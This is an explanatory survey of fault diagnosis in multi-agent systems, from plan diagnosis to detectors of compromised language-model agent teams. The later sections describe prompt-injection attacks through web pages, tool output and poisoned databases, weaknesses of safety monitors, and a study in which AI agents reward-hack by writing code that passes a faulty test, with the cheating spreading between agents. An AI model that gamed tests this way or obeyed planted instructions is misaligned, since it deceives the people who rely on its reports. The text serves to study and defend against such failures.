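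In the table, n is the number of agents, k the number of beliefs relevant to each, r the number of plans that fit an agent's behaviour, and g the largest possible number of groups, which is the number of roles times the number of plans.

| Method | What the agents send | Worst-case computing time grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | All their beliefs | (nk)² |
| Querying | Answers to selected questions | nr · 2^(2k) + (nk)² |
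| Grouping | Their plans, plus answers from representatives | (gk)² |

The first two ideas did little for large helicopter teams. Asking only about shared statements was hardly better than reporting, because most of the pilots' plans depended on the same statements. Only grouping, which builds on both ideas, scaled well. With teams of up to 150 pilots, it needed fewer messages than querying, and its computing time rose only slowly. The number of messages still grows with the team, because each agent has to state its plan.

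The helicopters had only two roles and four plans. In an artificial test with up to 132 agents, grouping was faster than reporting when there were at most 16 or 36 groups. With up to 64 groups, reporting was faster than grouping, and with up to 81, both reporting and querying were faster. Representatives therefore help when the team is much larger than the number of different things its members might be doing.

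Grouping also assumes that agents with the same role and plan hold the same beliefs, but they may not. If a plan ends when p or q is true, one agent may stop because of p and another because of q. Kalech and Kaminka believe such cases are rare and found none in their experiments. A more serious limitation is the assumption that communication works during the diagnosis, since the fault to be diagnosed in the original helicopter example was a broken radio.

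Once the contradictions are known, the agents have to decide who is wrong. Kalech and Kaminka suggest counting how many agents contradict each belief and being most suspicious of the belief with the highest count. This makes sense if sensors fail independently. But in the case F, F, W, both attackers have missed the way-point and only the scout has seen it, so the scout's correct belief would be the most suspect.

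### Checking permissions with matrices

Kalech, Lindner and Kaminka (2007), in *Matrix-Based Representation for Coordination Fault Detection*, make detection more efficient by changing how the monitor stores the rules. If each of n agents can be in one of m states, the team has mⁿ possible combinations of states. In their example, a shop with six workers and eight states has 262,144 combinations. They replace the list of permitted combinations with a matrix C, which has one row for each agent, one column for each state, and a 1 wherever the agent may be in that state.

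The monitor can observe the agents' actions but not their states. It records the actions in a matrix Θ of agents and actions, and a second matrix I shows which states each action could indicate. The product Ω = Θ · I gives the states that each agent could be in. The monitor then keeps only the entries that are 1 in both Ω and C. If an agent's resulting row is all zeros, no permitted state explains its action, and the monitor raises an alarm. Four of the six workers serve as an example.

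| Worker | Observed action | Possible states | Permitted states | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anny, manager | standing | break, idle, watching, guarding | talking to staff, watching | watching |
| Benny, cashier | standing | break, idle, watching, guarding | break, selling | break |
| Erny, storekeeper | carrying | selling, equipping | guarding | none |
| Frenny, guard | walking | watching, guarding, equipping | break, talking to staff | none |

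The check covers 6 × 8 = 48 entries. Like the most coherent hypothesis, it assumes no failure when the evidence is ambiguous, so it raises no false alarms as long as the matrices are correct, but it can miss failures. If the monitor cannot see a worker, it fills that worker's row with ones and continues the check.

One matrix cannot express every rule. The one here requires Erny to stand in for the guard. The shop may also want to allow the usual arrangement, in which Frenny guards and Erny equips the shop, but adding these permissions to the same matrix would allow both of them to guard at once. The shop can instead use a second matrix for the usual arrangement and raise an alarm only if the observations fit neither matrix. Under the second matrix, Erny's carrying and Frenny's walking would both be acceptable.

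With p alternative matrices, the check takes about n × m × p steps, which greatly reduces the computation if p stays small. But when designers combine several sets of alternatives that must all hold, the number of matrices multiplies, so a complicated rule can bring back much of the original computation. Kalech and colleagues point out that the program combines the matrices only once, before the team starts work, and that p stays fixed after that.

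This version detects failures but does not identify who caused them. Erny's empty row shows that his action does not fit the matrix, but he may be doing his usual job correctly while Frenny has failed to take the break that the matrix requires. *Diagnosis of coordination failures* (2012) extends the matrices to diagnosis and lets a single constraint cover many agents instead of two, which makes the method efficient for large teams.

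## Finding the faulty action in a joint plan

A team whose members agree on everything can still fail because one action did not work. *Model-Based Diagnosis of Multi-Agent Systems* (Kalech and Natan, 2022) surveys twenty years of research and separates coordination faults, such as the helicopter pilots' conflicting beliefs, from faults in the plan itself. A plan's failure is often easy to see, for example when a parcel is missing at the end, but the action responsible is harder to find because one early failure can stop the later actions of several other agents.

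### Components, observations and diagnoses

Model-based diagnosis needs a system description SD, which states how the system behaves, a set of components COMPS, and a set of observations OBS. Let h(c) mean that component c is healthy. A diagnosis problem exists when the assumption that every component is healthy contradicts the observations:

SD ∧ OBS ∧ (h(c) for every c in COMPS) ⊢ ⊥.

The symbols ⊢ ⊥ mean that the statements on the left lead to a contradiction. A diagnosis is a set of components Δ that removes the contradiction if its members are unhealthy and all other components are healthy:

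SD ∧ OBS ∧ (¬h(c) for every c in Δ) ∧ (h(c) for every c not in Δ) ⊬ ⊥.

A diagnosis is minimal if no smaller set contained in it also removes the contradiction. For example, if a torch does not light, {battery} and {bulb} are both minimal diagnoses. The set {battery, bulb} is also consistent with the dark torch, but it is not minimal.

To diagnose a plan, researchers treat each action of each agent as a component. A plan with 16 actions therefore has 16 components, even if only three agents carry it out.

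### A package that stays in its truck

*Diagnosing Multi-Agent STRIPS Plans* (Natan, Stern and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to plans written in terms of preconditions and effects. In its example, two trucks and an airplane carry package p1 from city 1 to city 2 and package p2 from city 2 to city 1.

| Step | Airplane | Truck 1 | Truck 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | drive to p1 | load p2 |
| 2 | | load p1 | drive to airport 2 |
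| 3 | | drive to airport 1 | unload p2 |
| 4 | load p2 | unload p1 | |
| 5 | fly to airport 1 | | |
| 6 | unload p2 | | |
| 7 | load p1 | load p2 | |
| 8 | fly to airport 2 | drive to p2's destination | |
| 9 | unload p1 | unload p2 | |

Suppose truck 2 reaches the airport but fails to unload p2 in step 3. The airplane then cannot load p2 in step 4 or unload it in step 6, and truck 1 cannot load it in step 7 or unload it in step 9. Five of the 16 actions fail, but only the first needs its own explanation.

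Natan and colleagues distinguish faulty actions from conflicted ones. An action is faulty if its preconditions hold beforehand but the resulting state is not the one it should have produced. It is conflicted if its preconditions do not hold beforehand. Truck 2's unloading is faulty, and the other four failed actions are conflicted. The diagnosis contains only the faulty action.

The same action can be faulty in one run and conflicted in another. If truck 2 fails to drive to the airport in step 2, its unloading in step 3 and the same four later actions are conflicted. The truck's position can distinguish the two diagnoses, but the package's position cannot, because p2 ends up inside truck 2 in both runs.

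Observing only the final state can leave more than one minimal diagnosis. Suppose the airplane finishes at airport 2 with p2 on board, while p1 is still at airport 1. The airplane may have failed to take off in step 5, or it may have flown to airport 1, failed to unload p2, failed to load p1 and flown back. The first diagnosis has one faulty action and the second has two, but neither contains the other, so both are minimal. Observing where the airplane was after step 5 would distinguish between them.

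Roos and Witteveen (2005) argue that dependencies between failing actions are often the norm in joint plans. A method that ignores them would count each knock-on failure as a separate fault, giving five faults in the first run above.

### Turning the plan into a logic puzzle

Natan and colleagues find diagnoses by translating the plan into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of "true" and "false" for a set of variables makes a formula true. Fast programs already exist for this task. The translation uses one variable for each fact at each time, such as "p2 is in truck 2 after step 3", and three variables for each action: healthy, faulty and conflicted. The formula contains these rules:

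- Exactly one of the three health variables is true for each action.
- If an action is healthy or faulty, all its preconditions hold beforehand.
- If an action is conflicted, at least one of its preconditions does not hold.
- If an action is healthy, its effects hold afterwards.
- If an action is faulty or conflicted, the facts it should have changed stay as they were.
- Facts that no action affects also stay as they were.

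The observations fix the values of some variables. Suppose a camera shows p2 in truck 2 at the airport both before and after step 3. The unloading cannot be healthy, because p2 would then be out of the truck. It cannot be conflicted, because its preconditions held, so the solver must mark it as faulty.

Natan and colleagues prove that the formula's solutions are exactly the valid diagnoses. In their tests on eight planning domains, the program found an average of one diagnosis in two domains but 115 in another, where somebody would still have to choose among them.

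### Diagnosis without sharing private actions

The central program needs information about every agent's actions. Companies that cooperate on deliveries may not want to reveal theirs, so Natan and colleagues also give each agent its own diagnosis program. A fact is relevant to an agent if it appears in the preconditions or effects of the agent's actions. Another agent's action is relevant if it involves one of those facts, but the agent may see only some of that action's preconditions.

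Suppose truck 2's drive in step 2 fails. The airplane finds no package at the airport and knows truck 2 should have unloaded one. It does not know about the drive, so it produces two diagnoses, one with a faulty unloading and one with a conflicted unloading. Truck 2 knows it never reached the airport. When the agents merge their results, they discard every combination in which two agents disagree about the health of an action, and only the conflicted unloading remains.

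The merged result contains the same diagnoses that the central program would find. Natan and colleagues state that no agent can infer the value of a fact that is relevant only to another agent. This protection seems limited, because the airplane still learns that the unloading was conflicted, and anyone who knows how trucks work could guess that truck 2 was late or empty.

Local diagnosis can produce many false candidates, because each agent knows fewer of the rules that would exclude them. In an improved version, the agent with the fewest possible diagnoses goes first and tells the others which health states it has ruled out, so they have less to search. The table gives average running times in milliseconds.

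| Planning domain | Central | Distributed | Improved distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 31 | 4,656 | 3,001 |
| Depot | 782 | 2,994 | 2,010 |
| Driverlog | 72 | 71 | 67 |
| Logistics | 142 | 136 | 13 |
| Rovers | 18 | 1,819 | 1,567 |
| Satellite | 21 | 11 | 18 |
| Taxi | 12 | 2,249 | 119 |
| Zenotravel | 7 | 3,104 | 2,307 |

Each domain had 2,000 test cases, with one to five faulty actions per run and a limit of ten seconds per case. The central program was clearly faster in five domains. In Zenotravel, the central program found one diagnosis on average, while the slowest agent in the improved distributed version found 4,622 local diagnoses. Preserving privacy slowed diagnosis little when the agents' actions rarely affected each other, and in Logistics the improved distributed version was about eleven times as fast as the central program.

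These tests measure only speed. The proofs guarantee correct results when the formula describes the world accurately, and the researchers simulated the faulty runs. *Privacy-aware Distributed Diagnosis of Multi-Agent Plans* (Natan and Kalech, 2022) had already presented methods for finding faulty agents without requiring the agents to share their plans. The fastest method let the agents work partly in sync and partly independently, and it needed about as much communication as the others.

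### Which action failed, and why

To decide what to repair, an engineer needs to know why an action failed as well as which action failed. *Primary and secondary diagnosis of multi-agent plan execution* (de Jonge, Roos and Witteveen, 2008) illustrates this with a suitcase that does not arrive on a flight from New York to Amsterdam. A primary diagnosis identifies the action that failed, such as sorting the luggage. A secondary diagnosis identifies the cause, which may lie in an agent, equipment or the environment. For example, a worker may forget to load the suitcase, a label reader may confuse AMS (Amsterdam) with AMM (Amman), or turbulence may damage the suitcase.

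Secondary diagnosis can also identify an agent that took no part in the plan. A maintenance team that neglected the label reader, for example, may be responsible for a sorting error weeks later. The distinction matters for prevention, because sending one suitcase on to Amsterdam does not fix the label reader, which could misroute the next one.

To find such causes, de Jonge and colleagues describe agents, equipment and actions with variables whose values can be "normal", "abnormal" or a specific fault, among others. An event (v, d, t) means that variable v unexpectedly takes the value d at time t. A diagnosis is a set of these events, and rules limit which changes are possible. For example, an airplane with a broken engine cannot go to having only a flat tyre unless somebody repairs the engine.

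If an action fails in an unknown way, its results are also unknown. This lets engineers diagnose faults they cannot describe in advance, but an unknown result is compatible with any observation. A diagnosis with many abnormal actions can therefore be consistent with every observation while predicting almost nothing. In earlier work, Roos and Witteveen prefer the diagnoses that correctly predict the most observations and, among those, the ones with the fewest failures. A program can find these in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the plan, but finding the smallest possible diagnosis is hard.

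*Cooperative Monitoring to Diagnose Multiagent Plans* (Micalizio and Torasso, 2014) uses "primary" and "secondary" differently. A primary failure is the original failed action, and a secondary failure is one of its knock-on effects. The three vocabularies correspond roughly as follows.

| | Natan and colleagues | de Jonge and colleagues | Micalizio and Torasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action that failed first | faulty action | primary diagnosis | primary failure |
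| Later actions that failed because of it | conflicted actions | no separate term | secondary failures |
| The cause of the first failure | not modelled | secondary diagnosis | refined explanation |

### Robots that supply each other's observations

Micalizio and Torasso study robots that deliver parcels in an office and often cannot see whether their own actions worked. Each robot knows only its part of the plan and which of its actions supply something that another robot needs. The robots do not share a clock, and their actions can take any length of time.

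The model of each action includes ways it can go wrong. A robot that carries a parcel from one desk to another may arrive normally, stay where it is because a wheel is blocked, go the wrong way or lose the parcel. The model also covers unforeseen events, after which every fact the action might have changed is unknown. After each action, the robot updates the set of histories that agree with its observations. If the action succeeded in all of them, its outcome is "ok", and if it succeeded in none, its outcome is "failed". Otherwise it is "pending".

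For example, robot A may put a parcel on the shelf for robot B but be unable to see whether it landed there. The outcome is pending, so A asks B whether the parcel has arrived. If B can see the parcel, A records a success. This may also settle earlier outcomes, because A could not have shelved the parcel without first loading it and riding up. If nobody can provide the missing information, A stops and starts a diagnosis. Each such link between two robots needs at most three messages.

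The robots exchange observations instead of beliefs, so each robot can interpret what it receives using its own knowledge. The helicopter pilots could copy a teammate's mistaken belief and spread the error. Exchanging observations protects against this only if the observations are correct. Micalizio and Torasso assume that they are, and that communication is reliable.

Separating original failures from knock-on failures also changes which explanation looks simplest. In one example, a robot discovers that the last of its eight actions has failed. It knows that action 4 succeeded and is unsure about the other six.

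| First failures | Knock-on failures | Total failed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5, 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 7, 8 | 3 |
| 6, 7 | 8 | 3 |
| 3, 6, 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | none | 1 |

Counting all failed actions would make the last explanation the best, although it requires an unforeseen event that the researchers consider very unlikely. Counting only primary failures leaves actions 1, 2 and 8 as equally good candidates. The robot can then rank action 8 last because actions 1 and 2 have known possible causes. This method accounts for failures that cause other failures, but it still assumes that primary failures are independent. For example, it would treat two stops caused by the same worn wheel as unrelated failures.

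Micalizio and Torasso tested teams of three to eight simulated robots on 30 plans for each team size. The robots could observe the effects of 100, 70 or 30 per cent of their actions. One comparison method treated every unconfirmed action as a failure. Another kept several possible histories but did not let the robots help each other.

When nothing went wrong and the robots observed everything, all three methods completed every plan. With only 30 per cent of actions observed, the cooperating robots performed at least 80 per cent of their actions and achieved 70 per cent of their subgoals in the worst scenario. They did better than both alternatives. Monitoring took at most 300 milliseconds per action, regardless of team size.

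In the diagnosis tests, the researchers caused one unexpected event in each plan. When the robots could observe everything, their preferred diagnoses always included the right action. With fewer observations, a robot sometimes stopped for lack of information and could not find the primary failure. The number of possible explanations averaged 38 in the worst scenario, but preferring those with the fewest primary failures reduced it to about three. The tests favour this preference because every plan contained only one primary failure. Plans with two or three independent failures would be a harder test.

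### Messages that fit no valid plan

A monitor can also check a team without seeing its actions if it can read the messages. Dix, Eiter and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring Agents using Declarative Planning*, describe what each message should accomplish and when an agent may send it. A planning program then generates all the intended plans for reaching the team's goal. The monitor compares the message log with these plans and discards any plan that no longer fits. When none remain, it reports the latest message as the "culprit". It also raises an alarm if the next message takes too long to arrive.

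The example is a post office where one program reports events, another coordinates the work and a third keeps the package database. There are three possible plans for delivering a package to a customer, Sue. In the first, a truck delivers it to her home. In the second, she collects it from the distribution centre before the truck leaves. In the third, she comes to the centre too late and has to be back home when the truck arrives. All three plans begin with the same messages: the sender drops off the package, the coordinator adds it to the database, and the package reaches the distribution centre.

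Suppose the log shows the drop-off followed immediately by the arrival at the distribution centre. No plan fits, because nobody added the package to the database. The monitor reports the arrival message as the culprit. The program that reports events sent that message and worked correctly, but the coordinator failed to send the missing message. The culprit is where the error became visible, so a developer still has to work out which agent caused it.

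The method can reveal errors in the design as well as in the code. If Sue comes to the centre after the truck has left, only the third plan remains, and it fails unless she gets home in time. A monitor that accepts any plan that might work raises no alarm, but one that accepts only plans guaranteed to work reports her attempt to collect the package, which shows that the designers did not allow for it.

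Dix and colleagues prove that an alarm always means the team has departed from its intended behaviour. They also prove that if the plans have a maximum length, every incorrect implementation can produce some message log that exposes the error, though that log may not occur during testing. The check is NP-hard in general, and the number of plans can become too large to store. The check also needs a complete log, because a lost message looks the same as one that nobody sent. It cannot detect an agent that sends all the right messages while doing the wrong thing.

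### Faults that come and go

A robot with a broken turning mechanism looks healthy as long as it drives in a straight line. Natan, Kalech and Bartak (2023), in *Diagnosis of Intermittent Faults in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that earlier methods assumed faulty agents always behave abnormally. Under that assumption, one straight journey would be enough to conclude that the robot is healthy.

One method combines many runs, recording for each whether the individual agents and the whole system succeeded. It builds on spectrum-based fault localisation, a software testing technique that rates a component as more likely to be faulty if it took part in many failed runs and few successful ones. In experiments, the algorithm outperformed competing methods of this type, and it did even better when it accounted for the planned interactions between agents. This is plausible because a working robot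 may fail whenever it has to wait for a broken one, and the plan shows which robots were waiting for which.

Such methods need less knowledge of how each action works, but they need enough varied runs. If two robots always work together, their failure records may be identical. The usual technique also collects all observations in one place. In *Distributed Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*, Natan, Stern and Kalech adapt it for systems where communication must be kept low or the data are private, with one algorithm for single faults and another for multiple faults. Finding the responsible agent from a single run without a formal model is a different problem, which has become important for language-model teams.

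### When the model is wrong

The package example assumes that a failed action has no effect. If truck 2 takes p2 to a warehouse instead of the airport, no combination of ineffective actions can put the truck there. The solver then finds no diagnosis, and the developer can at least infer that something is missing from the model. The developer can add wrong turns as a possible fault, or let the truck's position become unknown after any failure. The second option covers more faults but leaves more possible diagnoses.

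An outside event can lead to a false diagnosis rather than no diagnosis. Suppose truck 2 unloads p2 correctly, but an airport worker puts it back in the truck before the airplane can load it. To a monitor that sees only the final state, this looks the same as a failed unloading. Natan and colleagues assume that no outside events occur, so their program attributes the fault to the truck. They also assume that the monitor observes each state either completely or not at all, and they leave out actions that need two agents, such as lifting a heavy crate together.

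Son, Yeoh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Planning and Diagnosis with Commonsense Reasoning*, consider a truck that cannot reach its destination because of a flood. The planners did not mention floods, so all the listed preconditions for driving hold and the drive looks faulty. Son and colleagues add facts that no agent's action can change, along with rules such as

flood at l₁ ∧ road from l₁ to l₂ → road from l₁ to l₂ blocked.

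Driving now requires an unblocked road. The drive becomes conflicted instead of faulty by the definitions in the package example, and the truck is no longer to blame. Existing planning programs can still produce the plan, because the added facts make no difference under normal conditions.

Each agent sees only the facts involved in its own actions. When an action fails, the agent stops and works out which facts differ from what it expected. If it cannot explain a difference, it asks the agents it can communicate with. Son and colleagues show on several standard planning problems that this approach is feasible. The designers have to decide which everyday facts to include. If they list floods but not strikes, an airplane left unloaded because of a strike will still appear to have performed a faulty action.

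## Abnormal behaviour: comparing agents with past runs and with each other

Designers of language-model teams rarely write down preconditions, team plans or lists of everyday facts such as floods and strikes. A detector can instead learn what normal behaviour looks like from examples and score new behaviour by how far it differs from those examples. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

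An agent's behaviour can be called "normal" because it resembles behaviour in past runs or because it resembles what the other agents do in the same run. Suppose ten robots like robot B deliver parcels on the third floor.

| | Like the other robots today | Unlike the other robots today |
|---|---|---|
| Like its own past runs | An ordinary delivery | One robot goes the long way round, as it always has |
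| Unlike its own past runs | All ten robots avoid a corridor that closed this morning | One robot stops halfway down a corridor |

A detector that uses only past runs reports all ten robots on the day the corridor closes, and never reports the one that goes the long way round. A detector that compares the robots with each other reports that one robot, but not the change in all ten when the corridor closes. Kaminka and Tambe's helicopter pilots also compared themselves with teammates, but relied on plans that designers had written.

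Both comparisons detect unusual behaviour, which may not be harmful. *Agent System Operations* defines an anomaly as any event before, during or after a task that disrupts it or prevents its completion. That definition includes a mistake the team makes every day and excludes avoiding the closed corridor. A learned detector is therefore useful only if unusual and harmful behaviour usually coincide.

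### LumiMAS: comparison with past runs

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues) describes a system that learns from earlier runs of the same application. It logs every language model call and tool use, and when the application and each agent start and finish. It also records the text the agents produce and measurements such as duration and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

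LumiMAS detects anomalies with autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the input from those numbers. An autoencoder trained only on normal runs should rebuild normal runs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version.

One autoencoder takes the measurements for each agent in order, and another takes the agents' text after an encoder converts it into numbers. A third combines the compressed versions from the first two, then compresses and reconstructs the result. In one test, a malicious web page sent an agent from one deceptive link to the next. Such a loop increases the agent's running time and token count, so the first autoencoder should reconstruct these measurements poorly.

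After an alarm, a language model reads the log and chooses a category, such as bias or hallucination (invented content), from a fixed list. It can also answer "benign", which cancels the alarm. Another language model then goes through the run in chronological order, names the agent that first introduced the problem and describes how it led to the failure.

Solomon and colleagues trained the autoencoders on normal runs, of which they simulated more than 2,000 for each application. Each test set contained 200 runs, half of them with failures. For comparison, they had the language model GPT-4o judge every agent's inputs and outputs. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the share of normal runs that raised a false alarm.

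| Failure | LumiMAS | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 76.5% (11.6%) | 57.4% (6.4%) |
| Bias | 66.4% (32.6%) | 90.7% (11.2%) |
| Malicious text in the user's request | 80.2% (23.8%) | 70.5% (49.2%) |
| Malicious text on a web page | 94.1% (6.0%) | 54.7% (87.2%) |
| False records in the team's database | 47.7% (65.4%) | 79.7% (29.6%) |

The third row averages three kinds of attack. Across all seven kinds of failure, LumiMAS had an average accuracy of 75.0 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 26.7 per cent. Detection took 0.057 seconds per run, compared with 8.448 seconds for the fastest method that used a language model. It used no paid tokens, whereas the judge used about 2,200 to 6,600 per run. Training took less than five minutes on a GPU or a little over an hour on a CPU. These figures do not include the two language models that explain the alarms.

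LumiMAS did no better than chance at detecting false database records. The text-only autoencoder reached 71.5 per cent on this attack, so adding the measurements made detection worse. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to the attack being textual.

The system trains only on normal runs, but it also needs examples of failures to set its alarm threshold. Solomon and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on a separate set of runs, half of which contained failures. A team without such examples would have to set the threshold another way and might get worse results.

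The alarm classifier reduced false alarms by about 60 per cent, but it often misclassified attacks as hallucinations. The root-cause model identified the right agent more often than the judges did for attacks, but slightly less often for bias and hallucinations. An automatic scoring system gave the explanations an average of 7.5 out of 10, and experts also found them useful. However, the experts already had the correct label for each case, so their opinion does not show that the explanations would help an engineer who did not know what had gone wrong.

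### False alarms when failures are rare

Most runs of a working system should succeed, so a test set in which half the runs fail makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, calculate precision, the share of alarms that are real, as

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

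where π is the share of runs that are bad, TPR is the share of bad runs that the detector catches, and FPR is the share of normal runs that raise an alarm.

On average, LumiMAS caught 76.8 per cent of failures. If 20 out of 1,000 runs failed, the formula predicts that LumiMAS would catch about 15 of them and raise about 262 false alarms, so only one alarm in 18 would be real. If the classifying model then removed 60 per cent of the false alarms without removing any real ones, about one alarm in eight would be real.

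Abbasi and colleagues found the same problem in detectors of hijacked agents, which follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. They measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2 per cent of the runs were attacks, only 7.6 per cent of its alarms were for actual attacks. In the eleven earlier evaluations they checked, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples.

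### XG-Guard: comparison within one conversation

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, a system that compares agents with others in the same conversation. It does this to look for agents that an attacker has compromised through their instructions, tools or memory.

XG-Guard represents the team as a graph in which each agent is a point and an arrow shows who sends messages to whom. An encoder turns agent i's message into a vector (a list of numbers), xᵢ. A graph neural network then combines this vector with those of the agents that send messages to i:

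hᵢ = GNN(xᵢ, A) + xᵢ,

where A records the arrows. Adding xᵢ again at the end keeps the agent's own message from disappearing among its neighbours' messages.

The theme of the conversation, called the prototype, is the average over all N agents, and each agent's anomaly score is its distance from that average:

p = (h₁ + … + h_N) / N, sᵢ = dist(hᵢ, p).

If five agents are discussing a maths problem and a sixth is asking for somebody's address, the sixth should be furthest from the prototype. XG-Guard also does this calculation for individual tokens, because an attack may be only a few words in an otherwise normal message. It averages the token distances for each agent and puts both kinds of score on a common scale. The final score is

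message score + c × token score,

where c is the covariance of the two scores. It is positive if they tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. This weighting matters because an attacker's unusual words can pull the token prototype towards the attack and make the normal agents look distant. A negative c reverses the token scores when that happens. In one test with malicious tools, simply averaging the two scores lowered the AUROC from 0.996 to 0.483, which is worse than leaving the tokens out altogether (0.907).

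XG-Guard also learns from past conversations, all of them normal. It is trained to place each agent close to the theme of its own conversation and far from the theme of a different one. Past runs therefore determine how it measures distance, but whether an agent looks abnormal depends on the other agents in its conversation. Pan and colleagues state that this approach assumes most agents in the conversation are harmless.

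The XG-Guard paper reports tests on six sets of attacks and four arrangements of agents. It states that AUROC was above 0.90 in every setting, but its results range from 0.871 and 0.898 in two cases to above 0.99 in the best. The system cuts flagged agents' connections to the rest of the team. With malicious tools in a chain of agents, this reduced the share of agents behaving maliciously or wrongly after three rounds from 45.9 to 9.5 per cent.

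In these tests, XG-Guard always flagged the three agents with the highest scores, so the same setup would cut off three innocent agents on a healthy team.

### Do highlighted words explain an action?

XG-Guard explains an alarm by highlighting the tokens that contributed most to it. Each token's score is c times its distance from the token prototype. In Pan and colleagues' examples, the highlighted phrases include "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". Punctuation marks sometimes score highly too, because the encoder mixes information from nearby words into them.

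These highlights show an engineer where to look, and sometimes the highlighted words make the attack obvious. But the highlights do not explain why the agent wrote those words. An attacker could have made the agent write "find the personal details" by changing its instructions, tools or memory, and each change would need a different repair. The scores measure how much each word contributed to the detector's alarm, which may have little to do with what caused the agent's action. An honest agent that quotes a suspicious request to report it might get the same highlights.

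The highlights are also weak evidence that the alarm is correct. The factor c adjusts the token scores to agree with the message scores, so agreement between them is partly built into the method. Pan and colleagues offer only case studies. A better test would be to remove the highlighted words and see whether the anomaly score falls, or to measure whether the highlights help engineers find the fault.

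LumiMAS comes closer to an explanation because it names an agent and describes a chain of events. But a language model writes this account from the log, and a plausible chain may be false. To check it, an engineer would have to change the suspected step and run the agents again, as some methods for finding the decisive error in a failed run do.

### New tasks and systems

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on teams of agents solving puzzles in simulated escape rooms. In each puzzle, the agents must find the real clue among fakes, solve a maths or coding problem, find the right instrument and adjust its reading. The program that creates the room also creates the correct answers, so it can label every action as right or wrong without human help.

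In this benchmark, an anomaly is any wrong action, however common. The detector tests used 17,180 actions by teams running on five language models, and 19.7 per cent of the actions were wrong. The table shows the best detector for each amount of labelled training data.

| Training data | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | A Gemma 4 language model with instructions but no examples | 0.60 |
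| Normal actions only | DOMINANT, an autoencoder for graphs | 0.70 |
| A few labelled errors | DeepSAD, a neural network | 0.80 |
| Every action labelled | XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 0.88 |

Ma and colleagues tested methods similar to LumiMAS and XG-Guard, but not those two. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.51. BlindGuard, an earlier graph-based detector that also trains without labelled attacks, scored 0.42, although it had scored between 0.56 and 0.94 in the tests by Pan and colleagues. It probably scored higher there because those tests involved attackers, whose messages often depart from the topic, while an agent that makes an arithmetic mistake in an escape room is still talking about the puzzle.

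Planning errors were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51. In the most difficult rooms, solving one puzzle can lock an instrument that the team needs later. The choice looks harmless at the time, and the room may not become impossible to solve until several moves afterwards.

When several actions in a puzzle failed, the detectors caught on average 29 per cent of the first errors, 47 per cent of the middle ones and 29 per cent of the last. An engineer who starts from the first alarm may therefore begin after the original mistake.

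Detection also depended on which language model the team used. One detector based on a language model had an AUROC almost 0.38 higher on the easiest team model than on the hardest. Detectors trained with labelled errors were more consistent across team models. But Ma and colleagues mixed all the actions together before splitting them into 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing, so these detectors were tested on the same five models and kinds of task they had trained on.

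Abbasi and colleagues ran a stricter test, although on single agents using tools instead of teams. They trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, where the detectors achieved AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.52. One detector reached 0.996 when they both trained and tested it on the second benchmark. Within each benchmark, fixed attack phrases and other superficial patterns separated attacks from normal runs, and a detector that relies on such patterns can fail when they change.

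AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor, uses a language model to judge whether each action pursues a goal that the user did not set. It had not been trained on either benchmark and scored 0.930 on the second. But if attacks occurred in 2 per cent of runs, only 9.6 per cent of the alarms raised under its standard rule would be real.

Smaller changes can affect detectors less. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), a detector trained on labelled traces from five language models scored 0.767 on a sixth, on a measure that combines precision and recall. A detector trained on all six scored 0.793. The tasks were similar, so the result shows that a detector can transfer to a new model, but not whether it can transfer to a new kind of work. Solomon and colleagues report that LumiMAS usually needs retraining when a team's tools change, but not when its tasks change only slightly in meaning.

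### When cheating spreads

Comparing an agent with its peers assumes that most of the peers behave well. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a case where this assumption can fail. He fixed the designs and predictions in advance, then ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited code that treated specific test inputs as special cases. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

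Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code and whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

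Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. A reviewing agent rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, and did not label any code as accepted or rejected. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. No agent cheated on the networks' second problem.

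A cluster of cheats can form without one agent influencing another. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents that found a message board full of exploits had probably already been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's evidence for influence is stronger because he also planted cheats in the shared record and changed only what the agents saw.

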